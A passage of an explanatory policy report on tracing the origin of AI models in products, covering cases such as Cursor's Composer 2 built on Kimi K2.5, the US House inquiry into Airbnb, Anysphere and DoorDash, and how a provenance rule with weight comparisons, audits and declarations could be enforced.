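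Making such a proof takes far more computation than producing the answer, because the proof has to cover every calculation the model does, and a large model does billions for each word. Proving every answer from a busy service would therefore be impractical for the largest models. An auditor could instead demand proofs for a random sample of answers after the host has sent them. If the host had used another model for 10% of its answers, checking 30 would catch it about 96% of the time.

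### From a model's family to its country

Unlike an isotope test, these methods don't point to a country, so an inspector who has traced the camera's model to Lotus-7B still has to look up its developer. That takes a few minutes for a famous open-weight model, but if a Chinese company supplied the model privately under contract, there may be no published weights or answers to compare it with, and every test could fail to find a match.

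A timber laboratory can fill gaps in its reference library with estimates based on nearby trees. This method does not work for models, because a model whose answers fall halfway between those of a French and a Chinese model was not necessarily trained somewhere between the two countries. A model that resembles nothing in the library could come from anywhere.

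## Cases in which the model behind a product was found out

When outsiders have learned which AI model a company was using, an engineer had often left a revealing label in place or an executive had mentioned the model in public. In the best-documented case, a programmer found a Chinese model's name in the network traffic of an American coding tool within hours of its launch. Comparisons of model weights have mattered more in disputes over supposedly homegrown models, and at least one led to a false accusation.

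### Cursor's Composer 2

Anysphere, a San Francisco company, makes Cursor, a program that helps software developers write code with AI. Cursor has more than a million daily users and 50,000 business customers, according to a letter to the company from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). On March 19, 2026, Anysphere launched a model called Composer 2, which it advertised as "frontier-level coding intelligence". The company said it had made Composer 2 by further training an existing base model, but did not say which one.

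VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* describes how a developer known as Fynn identified the model. Fynn read Cursor's requests using a proxy, a program that sits between an app and the internet and displays what the app sends. One request contained the model's internal name, which included "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in January. "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, in which a developer trains a model by rewarding good results, and "0317" is probably March 17, two days before Composer 2 launched.

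Fynn wrote, "At least rename the model ID." Cursor had blocked this kind of inspection for its previous model and quickly did the same for Composer 2, so anyone who tried a few days later would probably have found nothing.

A name is weak evidence by itself, because engineers can call a model whatever they like. But Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, confirmed the connection within hours, and co-founder Aman Sanger said it had been "a miss" not to mention Kimi. Moonshot also confirmed it in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), which said Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under "an authorized commercial partnership". Anysphere's bills for the model may therefore have come from Fireworks, so an auditor looking for payments to Chinese companies could easily have missed Kimi.

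The tokenizer, the component that splits text into word fragments, may have been a second technical clue. BestHub's *Is Cursor's Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?* reports that Moonshot employees tested Composer 2's tokenizer and found it identical to Kimi's. If this is right, some people at Moonshot had to test the product to learn that it contained their own model. A matching tokenizer is suggestive but not proof, because a company can copy a tokenizer without using the model's weights.

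Anysphere has been more open since then. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, names Kimi K2.5 as the base model and explains the choice. The team compared candidates on how well they predicted Anysphere's own code, how much they knew about programming and how well they tracked a program's changing state, and also considered how efficiently they ran. The next version, Composer 2.5, also started from Kimi K2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

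Composer 2 would also be hard to classify under a rule on origin. Robinson said that about a quarter of the computing power behind it went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. If so, Anysphere used about three times the base model's compute, or nine times the one-third threshold in the EU's guidelines. Composer 2 would count as Chinese under a test of lineage, but as American under a test of who did most of the training.

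### What the House inquiry added

On April 29, 2026, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China opened a joint inquiry into American companies' use of Chinese models. They wrote to Anysphere and Airbnb, and in July they wrote to the food delivery company DoorDash.

The public already knew that all three used Chinese models. Fynn had exposed the one behind Composer 2. Airbnb chief executive Brian Chesky had said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). DoorDash co-founder Andy Fang had posted on X that the company gave lower-level AI work to Kimi K2.6, Quartz (2026) reported.

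But the inquiry could get details that outsiders could not. In its letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) asked for the name, version, developer and purpose of every Chinese model Airbnb was using or testing, and whether each ran on Airbnb's own computers or someone else's. For any model reached through an outside service, it asked Airbnb to identify every firm that handled the data, where the firm was incorporated and where its servers were. The chairmen asked Anysphere for internal messages about whether and when to tell customers where its model came from.

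The letters were requests, not subpoenas, and gave the companies two weeks. All three eventually provided documents and briefed committee staff, according to IANS.

Airbnb told the committees that it ran customized Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Guests would have had little chance of noticing the second model, since it summarizes conversations after they end.

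DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that had each cost at least $5,000 to run, its threshold for "non-trivial" use, according to Bot Mutiny's *House Committees Say Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor Maker Anysphere Use Chinese Open-Weight* (2026).

The number of model families, twenty-five, is a poor measure of how much DoorDash depends on them. The threshold guarantees only $125,000 of spending in total, which is very little for a company of DoorDash's size, though the true amount could be much higher. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model, which is part of a larger system, could take up to six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

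Payments to developers are no better as a measure, since neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one. They still had to pay for computing power, but a cloud company's bill may look the same whichever model the customer runs. DoorDash could apply its $5,000 threshold only because it could somehow assign computing costs to each model. An investigator would learn much more from internal records of those costs than from a list of suppliers.

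Purchasing documents can reveal more when the buyer specifies the model. The committees examined a July tender for a Chinese military cyber training facility that required the supplier to integrate DeepSeek. Another military project called for models from four Chinese developers to run on a network with no internet connection. Cursor's customers, by contrast, bought Composer 2 without knowing which model it was built on.

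### The committees' figure for downloads

According to the committees' November report, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading open-model website over the preceding year. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* gives a Chinese share of 44.2% for popular new models on Hugging Face. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reports a Stanford estimate of 17.1% for all downloads from August 2024 to August 2025, slightly ahead of the American share. These figures probably differ because the Chinese share grew over time and because each count includes different models.

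These figures don't measure how much people use the models. Airbnb could download Qwen once and use it to answer 80,000 messages a day, while a programmer's automated test might download the same model every hour without any customer using it. Download counts also don't show whether a model ended up in a product, and they leave out people who use a model on someone else's servers.

The letter to Anysphere cites an estimate that Chinese models' share of the world's AI workloads rose from 1% in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025. Workload share would be a closer measure of actual use, but the estimate comes from a post on the blogging site Medium and needs much better support before anyone relies on it.

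### The politics of the inquiry

Only the two Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, signed the April letters, though they sent copies to the committees' senior Democrats. House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026), the press release that opened the inquiry, calls the models "Chinese Communist AI models". But the chairmen acknowledged in their letter to DoorDash that Chinese models can offer competitive performance at lower cost, according to House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026).

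The committees' politics matter little for the findings about which models the three companies use, because the companies supplied that information themselves. The committees call the companies "illustrative, not exhaustive", so the cases can't show what share of American companies use Chinese models.

American companies are generally free to use these models, according to a CNBC article reposted on Slashdot. Bot Mutiny read about the first 20 pages of the 50-page report and found no allegation in them that any of the three companies had broken the law. None of the companies immediately responded to a request for comment for *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). In July, DoorDash had said it looked forward to discussing with the committees how it uses AI "safely and responsibly".

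Chinese state media didn't dispute that American companies use Chinese AI models. Experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) said the lawmakers wanted to curb adoption of Chinese AI and would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

China's government has rejected the separate accusation that Chinese developers stole abilities from American models through distillation. The letter to Anysphere cites disclosures by American developers in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had collected more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Developers of the copied models can find this kind of evidence by looking for suspicious accounts and traffic, but outsiders generally can't check it.

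A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington called the American theft accusations unfounded and politically motivated, according to Sputnik's *China Rejects US Accusations Regarding AI, Calls It Deliberate Attack* (2026). In July, China's commerce ministry had already accused many American companies of distilling Chinese models (CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026)). If the accusation against Moonshot is true, Composer 2 could be an American company's adaptation of a Chinese model that had learned partly from American ones.

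### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

Developers are sometimes accused of presenting a model derived from another as their own. On June 30, 2025, the Chinese company Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, an open model with 72 billion weights. Four days later, someone using the name HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub alleging that Pangu was derived from Qwen 2.5 14B, a smaller Alibaba model.

According to Zhang (2025), the paper reported a correlation of 0.927 between the distributions of attention-layer weights in the two models. Attention layers are the parts of a language model that relate each word to the words around it. HonestAGI also pointed to a notice in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

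Huawei's AI laboratory replied the next day that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). It described Pangu as the first large model built entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips. It also said it had followed the relevant standards when using other open-source code (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*).

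That would explain the copyright notice. The code builds and runs a model, and a company can legally reuse Alibaba's code and still train its own weights, starting from random numbers. The notice is good evidence that Huawei used some of Alibaba's code, but not that it used Alibaba's weights.

The correlation is more direct evidence about the weights, but it is hard to interpret. A score of 0.927 means little unless unrelated models reliably score much lower. The correlation also compares the overall spread of the weights, which might be similar in independently trained models if their designs and training methods are similar. The test by Zhu and colleagues, which matches individual units in two models, would be much stronger evidence.

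The author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica but gave no name, and the paper later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy. A person claiming to be a former Huawei employee made a similar accusation, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025). Neither these claims nor Huawei's denial settles the dispute. An import rule based on nationality would apply the same way whoever is right, because Huawei and Alibaba are both Chinese, but the same evidence against a Korean or French model could determine whether customers were allowed to buy it.

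### A false alarm in South Korea

South Korea's government is funding a project to develop independent AI models, which participants must train "from scratch". One entry was Solar Open 100B, a model with 100 billion weights from the Korean company Upstage. On January 1, 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of another Korean AI company, Sionic AI, claimed on social media that Upstage had derived the model from GLM-4.5-Air, made by China's Zhipu AI.

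Ko had compared the two models' LayerNorm parameters, according to KoreaTechDesk. These are small sets of weights that rescale the signals passing through a model. Their cosine similarity was 96.8%. For two lists of numbers, *a* and *b*, this measure is

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²).

Cosine similarity is a risky measure to use on LayerNorm weights. Developers usually set them all to 1 before training, and they often remain positive, so any two lists of them will tend to score high. For example, the lists (1.2, 0.8, 1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1, 0.8, 1.2) have a cosine similarity of 95.6%, even though each is above 1 where the other is below 1. In longer lists, if the weights average 1 and typically differ from it by 0.18, two independent models would score about 97%.

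Upstage responded the next day with a public briefing in Seoul. About 70 people from industry and government attended, and about 2,000 watched online at the same time, according to Digital Today. Chief executive Kim Sung-hoon showed the training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved at intervals during training. He said that Upstage had trained the model from scratch, and that a developer who does so may still use another model's architecture.

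Checkpoints are useful evidence because a model that starts from random weights can't do much at first and improves gradually. If Upstage had started with Zhipu's weights, the earliest checkpoints should already have worked well and resembled GLM. Someone could perhaps fake such checkpoints, but that would take much more effort than renaming a model.

The dispute ended with an official apology, according to Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention*. The apology and the training records make it very likely that the accusation was wrong. A false match could have seriously harmed Upstage, because Ko's company was a competitor and the government was due to evaluate the project's models in mid-January.

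Upstage could answer within a day because it had kept its records. Checkpoints for a model this large take up a lot of storage, so a smaller company might have deleted them and, even if innocent, had no quick way to prove it.

### How many cases remain hidden

Most of the clues in these cases would be easy to remove if a company wanted to hide its model.

| What pointed to the model | Where | How a company could remove the clue |
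|---|---|---|
| A name in network traffic | Composer 2 | Rename the model or block inspection |
| An executive's public remarks | Airbnb, DoorDash | Say nothing |
| A copyright notice in published code | Pangu | Delete the notice or keep the code private |
| A comparison of published weights | Pangu, Solar Open | Keep the weights private |

Companies in the United States currently have little reason to hide their use of Chinese models, and some advertise it. According to the CNBC report, Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase and Flo Crivello of the AI startup Lindy have publicly promoted Chinese models as a way to cut costs. If a law banned the models, executives would presumably stop posting about these savings, and investigators would lose the source that led them to Airbnb and DoorDash.

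Cursor was also unusually likely to get caught. Its customers are programmers, some of whom know how to inspect an app's traffic and enjoy doing so. People who buy a security camera or call an insurance company are much less likely to check which model it uses. Even if they do, their network traffic may not reveal the model's name if it runs on a server behind several other companies' software.

The known cases show that outsiders can sometimes identify a hidden model, but they could be most of the cases that exist or a tiny fraction. A random sample of products would give a much better idea of how common hidden models are. If investigators examined 300 randomly chosen products and found undeclared Chinese models in 30, the true share would probably be between 7% and 14%, plus any cases their tests had missed.

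## How a rule on AI provenance could be enforced

In late 2026, American companies could generally build Chinese AI models into their products without disclosing it. The US government had banned one Chinese developer's products from its civilian agencies and had stopped approving new foreign-made versions of certain devices. Officials and lawmakers were considering a disclosure rule, a broader purchasing ban and a standard for AI provenance.

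### Rules and proposals in the United States

The Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop buying products from the AI developer DeepSeek and remove those they had, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The order, dated July 24, 2026, and published in the Federal Register in October, also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Agencies can request exceptions, and national security systems are exempt. Private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

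Agencies may find it hard to apply the phrase "DeepSeek implementations". It presumably covers a vendor's chatbot that runs DeepSeek's weights, but it may not cover a Llama model that the vendor trained on DeepSeek's answers. Until agencies have removed everything, the order encourages them to monitor traffic in and out of their networks. Monitoring could reveal an app that sends data to DeepSeek's servers in China, but probably not a copy of the model on an American server.

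The order doesn't cover other Chinese developers either. A federal website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill, would go further and bar agencies, unless they get special approval, from buying or using AI from companies tied to China's Communist Party or other foreign adversaries. A federal council would also maintain a database of AI developed in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, MeriTalk reports. The bill had not passed by October 2026, according to its sponsor's statement in the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). Another bill would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US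 edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

The Treasury Department and the White House science office have discussed a rule that would require private companies like Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials hope this would discourage companies from using such models without restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear in November whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule.

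Officials would have to decide how much retraining exempts a company from disclosure. Thomson Reuters says it has "substantially retrained" the Qwen model it uses and runs it entirely on its own infrastructure. If retrained models were exempt, every company would have a reason to call its model retrained.

The House committees that investigated Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash made 12 recommendations in November. They want a provenance standard and an AI bill of materials, according to Smalley. They also want to ban Chinese models from federal systems, contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. The ban on federal use would have a narrow waiver process, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

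### The FCC's ban on foreign-made robots

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can already keep devices off the US market, because most devices that emit radio signals need its approval before companies can import or sell them. According to *US Multilateral Trade and Policy Developments* (2026), a report from Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO, the FCC stopped approving new foreign-made mobile robots and internet-connected power inverters, which convert current from solar panels and batteries, on July 28, 2026.

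A device counts as a robot under the ban only if it contains or connects to software that controls it, "including firmware and AI or machine-learning model weights". But the weights hardly affect whether the robot counts as foreign. A robot is foreign-made unless its maker builds it in the United States and American components make up more than 65% of total component cost (75% from 2029).

Suppose a company in Ohio builds a robot from $10,000 of components, $7,000 of which are American, and controls it with a free Chinese model. The model adds nothing to the cost, so the robot is 70% American and can be approved. A robot built in Mexico from the same components but controlled by an American model can't be approved without an exemption.

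The exemption process comes closer to checking AI provenance. Applicants must submit a bill of materials, state the country of origin of the software and firmware, and identify the companies responsible for the software. They must also disclose their owners and directors, and any arrangement that lets a foreign government influence them. With an added line for the base model, the form would cover most of the information needed for an AI declaration.

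The FCC also regulates changes to approved devices. Its rules would normally prevent makers of banned types of device from making even routine changes to devices approved earlier. The FCC has waived this restriction until at least January 2029 for basic software updates that keep a device working, such as security patches. An update that replaces an American AI model with a Chinese one might not qualify, but the FCC could object only if it found out about the replacement.

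The robot ban doesn't apply to cars, which have a separate rule on connected vehicles that makes importers declare the origin of their software.

### Adapting the older laws to AI

Like the conflict-minerals rule, the White House disclosure idea could let a company comply by reporting that it doesn't know the origin. Disclosure should work better for models that a company's own engineers chose than for models inside software it buys. DoorDash, for example, was able to list its Chinese models and estimate what each had cost to run. A useful rule would therefore require the name and version of the model in each product, and wouldn't accept a general statement that some products may contain Chinese AI.

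A presumption like the one in the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act needs a list. For AI, the list should name models as well as companies, because a free download leaves no invoice to check against company names. It should also include a reference copy of a model's weights wherever the developer has published them. The database proposed in the No Adversarial AI Act could serve as this list if it stored those copies.

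The presumption should apply when a test finds a match or when a company refuses to let inspectors test its model. Applying it to every model with incomplete records would block many permitted models, since most models on Hugging Face don't list a parent model.

The EU Deforestation Regulation's requirement to file a statement before sale probably suits AI best. An engineer can record a model's name in minutes when choosing it, while an investigator might need weeks to identify it two years later. The company that first sells a product containing the model could file the model's lineage in an official register and get a reference number. Later sellers would pass on the number, and a customs officer would only need to check that the number existed and matched the product.

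Someone would still have to check the statements, because a company could enter a false lineage in the register as easily as false farm coordinates. Auditors could do this at companies that handle many firms' models, much as they audit mineral supply chains at smelters.

### Which companies could play the smelter's part

Cloud companies that sell access to AI models are the strongest candidates for audits. An auditor could compare their billing records with their customers' declarations. Airbnb gets its Chinese models through US-based providers, and Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks AI, so audits of those providers could have found both uses.

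Some cloud companies only rent out computers, though, and normally don't inspect the files their customers load. Requiring inspections would be intrusive, and customers could encrypt their files. Thomson Reuters runs its Qwen model on its own infrastructure, so auditing companies that sell access to models probably wouldn't reveal it.

Marketplaces that connect programmers with many models also have good records. OpenRouter publishes data on how much text each model handles, and the three most popular models in October 2026 were Chinese. A regulator could fairly easily get customer-level data from such a company, but a customer might use the model only for an experiment.

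Hugging Face and other repositories hold the models' weights, so they could compare each upload with well-known base models and add the parent model's name where the uploader left it out. This would improve the public record more than asking uploaders to name the parent. But a repository can't see which product a downloaded file goes into, and users could move to a repository in another country.

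App stores could require developers to disclose which models their apps use, and could scan apps for model files. But they can't see what runs on a developer's server, and a lot of business software never goes through an app store.

Large developers could sign the first statement in a model's lineage. American developers might sign to keep their customers, but Chinese developers have little reason to help a government exclude their models. This could change if more Chinese licenses require large users to negotiate separate agreements, because developers would then have a list of customers and a reason to look for companies that hadn't paid.

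The largest gap is private use of downloaded weights, which none of these intermediaries would see. To detect it, investigators would need internal records, help from employees, or tests of the product's answers. Crimes committed with a model are even harder to prevent with a provenance rule. For example, no product declaration would have stopped whoever attacked several South Korean banks in autumn 2026, using what the House Homeland Security Committee reports was a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

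### Evasion routes and the checks for them

Companies could evade an AI rule in much the same ways that traders evade the rules on minerals and cotton, and each method of evasion needs a different check.

| How a company could evade the rule | Main check | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a restricted model and rename it | Compare the weights with those of restricted models | A derivative of a model that was never published |
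| Supply a restricted model through a host or reseller in a third country | Make test purchases and compare the reseller's sales with its own purchases | A host that switches models between tests |
| Move the developer's headquarters abroad | Fix the model's origin on the date its training ended | Models that the company trains after moving |
| Distill a restricted model into a new one | Examine training records and look for the teacher's watermark | Copying from a teacher with no watermark, by a company that deleted its records |
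| Change the model in a software update | Require a new declaration and retest products already on sale | A change that the company reverses before the next test |

Renaming is the easiest of these to detect if inspectors can get the weights. A good weight test can still detect a model's ancestry after a small amount of fine-tuning, even if the developer removes every mention of the original name.

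Comparing a reseller's sales with its purchases works only for closed models. Suppose a reseller bills its customers for 10 billion word fragments from an American model but has bought only 2 billion from the model's developer. Unless it reused stored answers, the other 8 billion must have come from somewhere else. This mass-balance check is similar to adding up what five smelters bought from one small mine and comparing the total with the mine's output. It wouldn't work for an open model such as Llama, because a host can run its own copy without buying anything from Meta.

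Relocation is mostly a legal problem, and setting a fixed date of origin deals with it for downloaded weights. For a hosted service, regulators also have to keep checking who owns the service.

Distillation is the hardest to police, especially when the teacher model's reasoning is hidden. A rule that punished companies only for failing to declare deliberate distillation would catch fewer companies than a ban on every model that had learned from a restricted one. But the narrower rule would not ban products because a statistical test found that their writing style resembled a restricted model's.

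### Inspecting a camera

Suppose a country bans security cameras that contain a listed developer's model or any model fine-tuned from one. Lotus Labs, the invented Chinese company in the sample bill of materials, is on the list. Maple Vision, the invented American company, fine-tuned Lotus-7B to make StreetView Captioner. Maple Vision tells a Malaysian camera factory that it trained the model itself, and the factory stores the model in each camera's memory.

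The importer asks the factory for a bill of materials, and the factory gets one from Maple Vision. The bill gives the model's hash and lists no parent model. The importer files the bill in the register and puts the reference number on its customs form. A computer confirms that the entry is complete and that Maple Vision isn't on the list, so nobody has a reason yet to stop the cameras.

An inspector could find the problem through a tip, a random check, or a plausibility check on Maple Vision's computing bills. The inspector sends one camera to a laboratory, which copies the model file and calculates its hash. The hash matches the declaration, which shows only that the camera contains the file Maple Vision described.

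The laboratory then compares the weights with its library of restricted models and finds a very strong match with Lotus-7B. If the camera's memory is encrypted, the customs agency orders the importer to supply a readable copy. The laboratory must confirm that the camera runs the same model as the copy, for example by giving both the same pictures and comparing their outputs.

A match shows that the models are related, but not which came first. The agency therefore detains the shipment and gives the importer 30 days to respond, as US customs does when it suspects a link to Xinjiang. Maple Vision can clear itself with early checkpoints, as Upstage did, or with evidence that both models descend from a permitted one. Here it has neither, and Lotus-7B came out a year before StreetView Captioner.

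The agency refuses the shipment. If it has legal power over Maple Vision, it also fines the company for the false statement. Otherwise it can add Maple Vision to the list. The importer should face a smaller penalty or none if it asked the right questions and Maple Vision lied.

The importer can also replace the model with a permitted one by updating the cameras' software, without taking them apart, an option that an importer of Xinjiang cotton doesn't have. A sensible rule would allow this under supervision and require a few of the cameras to be retested before they are released. Cameras already in people's homes could get the same update, though some would probably never be online to receive it.

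### Inspecting a chatbot sold from abroad

Suppose a company in Singapore sells a customer support chatbot to a shop in the same country. The company declares that the chatbot runs Llama, but it actually runs Lotus-7B. No goods cross the border, so the rule has to apply to the sale of the service. The company must register and appoint a local representative, and local businesses may buy only registered chatbots.

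The shop looks up the registration number before it signs the contract. The contract requires the seller to report any change of model and to let regulators test the service. A small shop can do this much, but it can't realistically investigate the model itself.

An inspector tests the chatbot using the shop's account, so that the seller can't easily recognize the test and switch models. The inspector sends a few thousand prompts and compares the answers with those of Lotus-7B and a range of unrelated models. To link the chatbot to Lotus-7B, the inspector needs an unusually close match between their answers. Differences from ordinary Llama aren't enough, because the seller may have fine-tuned Llama or given it long instructions about the shop's return policy.

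A close match would justify asking for better evidence, such as the model file, the host's usage records, and a signed report from secure hardware. An honest seller can use these to clear itself, though only the hardware report shows which file produced the answers the shop receives.

If the seller refuses, the regulator can't detain anything and may have no power to search an office in Singapore. But it can suspend the registration, order local customers to stop using the chatbot, and fine those that continue. It could also fine the local representative. If the seller offers the chatbot to individuals through an app, the regulator can ask the app stores to remove it.

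Customers would need time to switch. A regulator could allow a few weeks by default and longer for a company that shows why it needs more time. DoorDash, for example, might do so for the model it said could take six months to replace.

The seller could switch to Llama during the investigation and back to Lotus-7B afterwards. Suppose it used Lotus-7B on 10% of days. Testing on one random day each month would then have a 72% chance (1 − 0.9¹²) of landing on at least one of those days in a year. The chance of catching the seller would be lower, because the test can miss a restricted model.

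### The work for an honest company

An honest seller of either product would have to identify the models in it, get evidence of their lineage, and keep the declaration up to date. The hours below are guesses based on the assumption that suppliers cooperate, the camera's model changes twice a year, and the chatbot's changes monthly.

| Task in the first year | Camera | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Find out which models the product uses | 4 hours | 4 hours |
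| Get signed lineage statements and check them | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| File the declaration | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Appoint a local representative | Not needed | 8 hours |
| Update the declaration, at 3 hours per change | 6 hours | 36 hours |
| Total | 22 hours | 60 hours |

At $100 an hour, the camera importer would spend $2,200, or 4.4 cents for each of 50,000 cameras. The chatbot seller would spend $6,000, or $300 for each of 20 business customers. Updates account for more than half of the chatbot seller's hours, so a regulator could save it a lot of work by requiring a new declaration only when the base model changes.

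Costs would be much higher if a supplier refused to cooperate, or if the importer had to prove that a match was false. For a small importer, a month's delay might cost more than years of filing declarations.

### Source code and trade secrets

Several trade agreements bar governments from demanding a program's source code as a condition of import or sale. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada that took effect in 2020 applies this ban to software owned by companies from the other member countries, and to algorithms expressed in the code. If Canada required every importer to hand over its AI software for inspection, an American company like Maple Vision could object.

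The same agreement lets a regulator demand source code for a specific investigation or inspection, with safeguards against unauthorized disclosure. The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement, limits its ban on demanding source code to mass-market software and excludes critical infrastructure. A rule that required a declaration from everyone but files only from companies under inspection would therefore be legally much safer than one that required every file in advance.

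It is also unclear whether weights count as source code. Nobody writes them line by line, and people can't read them as instructions, but they determine how the program behaves. A government could reduce the legal risk by asking for a hash and the model's lineage in the declaration, since neither reveals any code.

Lineage can still be a trade secret, so the register could keep the full lineage confidential and give the public only the reference number, or perhaps the developer's country. That would protect Maple Vision, but outsiders like the programmer who identified Cursor's model couldn't check the entry. Global Witness had a similar problem when ITSCI refused to release its mine records. Letting approved researchers examine the register might be a reasonable compromise.

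### Discrimination under WTO rules

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid a country from treating one member's goods worse than similar goods from another member or from its own producers. A ban on cameras with Chinese models could be challenged as discrimination between members, because a camera with a French model may do the same job. The FCC's robot ban avoids naming China by applying to every foreign country, but that makes its preference for domestic products explicit. Services have separate rules, and a country's duties under them depend partly on which sectors it has agreed to open.

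A tracing rule can fail even if it bans nothing. A US rule required shops to label meat with where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered. Canada and Mexico challenged the rule at the WTO and won. Ranchers and meatpackers had to keep much more detailed records than the labels showed, and the cost gave meatpackers a reason to avoid imported animals. Congress repealed the rule for beef and pork in 2015. An AI rule could have the same problem if it required companies to report a model's full lineage but tell buyers only that a product "contains foreign AI".

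The United States would probably defend an AI rule on national security grounds and argue that the WTO can't review that defense. WTO panels rejected that argument in 2022 in disputes over steel tariffs and the labeling of goods from Hong Kong. The United States appealed both rulings to a body that no longer had enough members to hear cases, so neither became final.

Retaliation is therefore a more immediate risk than losing a case. China's commerce ministry said the FCC's robot and inverter bans targeted Chinese companies and suggested it might respond. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel had approved export restrictions on these companies, but the administration delayed them to avoid friction with Beijing. Even with an excellent testing laboratory, a provenance rule would achieve little if the government was unwilling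 to add important companies to the list.

### Free speech in the United States

A disclosure rule would also have to survive a First Amendment challenge. In 2014 a federal appeals court upheld the meat labels because the government can usually require sellers to give customers plain, uncontroversial facts about a product. The same court struck down the conflict-minerals statement. In 2015 it explained that the more lenient test it had used for meat applied to advertising and point-of-sale labels, but not to statements in companies' reports and on their websites.

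A notice saying "This assistant uses Qwen, developed by Alibaba in China" is much closer to a country-of-origin label on meat than to a declaration that a product has not been found to be conflict-free. But the White House idea would have companies post the information on their websites, partly to discourage them from using the models. A company could argue that this forces it to join a campaign against its own supplier. A requirement to show a factual notice where customers use the chatbot would be easier for the government to defend, and a requirement to file the information confidentially with a regulator would be easier still.

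A repository ordered to remove Chinese models could argue that the First Amendment protects their weights, since another federal appeals court held in 2000 that it protects source code. The government has much more freedom to decide what its own agencies buy.

### Whether a partial rule is worth having

Even a rule with large gaps could show the government where many of the models are. Most companies that use Chinese models do so to save money and have no particular wish to deceive anyone. Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash answered the House committees' questions without a subpoena. If researchers later found a serious flaw in Qwen, a register that identified thousands of products needing an update would be useful even if it missed thousands more.

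The House chairmen make a similar case by pointing to Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned about the two Chinese companies' telephone equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion program to replace it. Early records of AI models might help avoid a repeat, though waiting would probably cost less than the comparison suggests, because replacing a model doesn't require work on cell towers.

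The case against a partial rule is that it would mostly burden the companies that obey it. Suppose Airbnb posts a notice that it uses Qwen, while a competitor runs the same model on its own servers and doesn't disclose it. Airbnb could lose some customers to that competitor because it followed the rule.

Penalties can deter companies from hiding a model's origin only if the companies have a realistic chance of getting caught. If hiding a Chinese model saves a company $1 million a year and the company has a 5% annual chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed $20 million for hiding to lose money on average. If random inspections raise the chance to 30%, a penalty of about $3.3 million is enough. Governments rarely impose fines of $20 million for a missing declaration, so they would do better to spend money on inspections.

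The objection about honest companies is strongest against a general duty to post notices, because every company with a website would have to comply and a regulator could inspect very few of them. It is weaker for government contractors and makers of cameras or robots. These companies need a contract or an approval before they can sell, so the government can demand records and test the model first. A company that lies also risks losing access to a whole market, which would probably deter it more than a fine.
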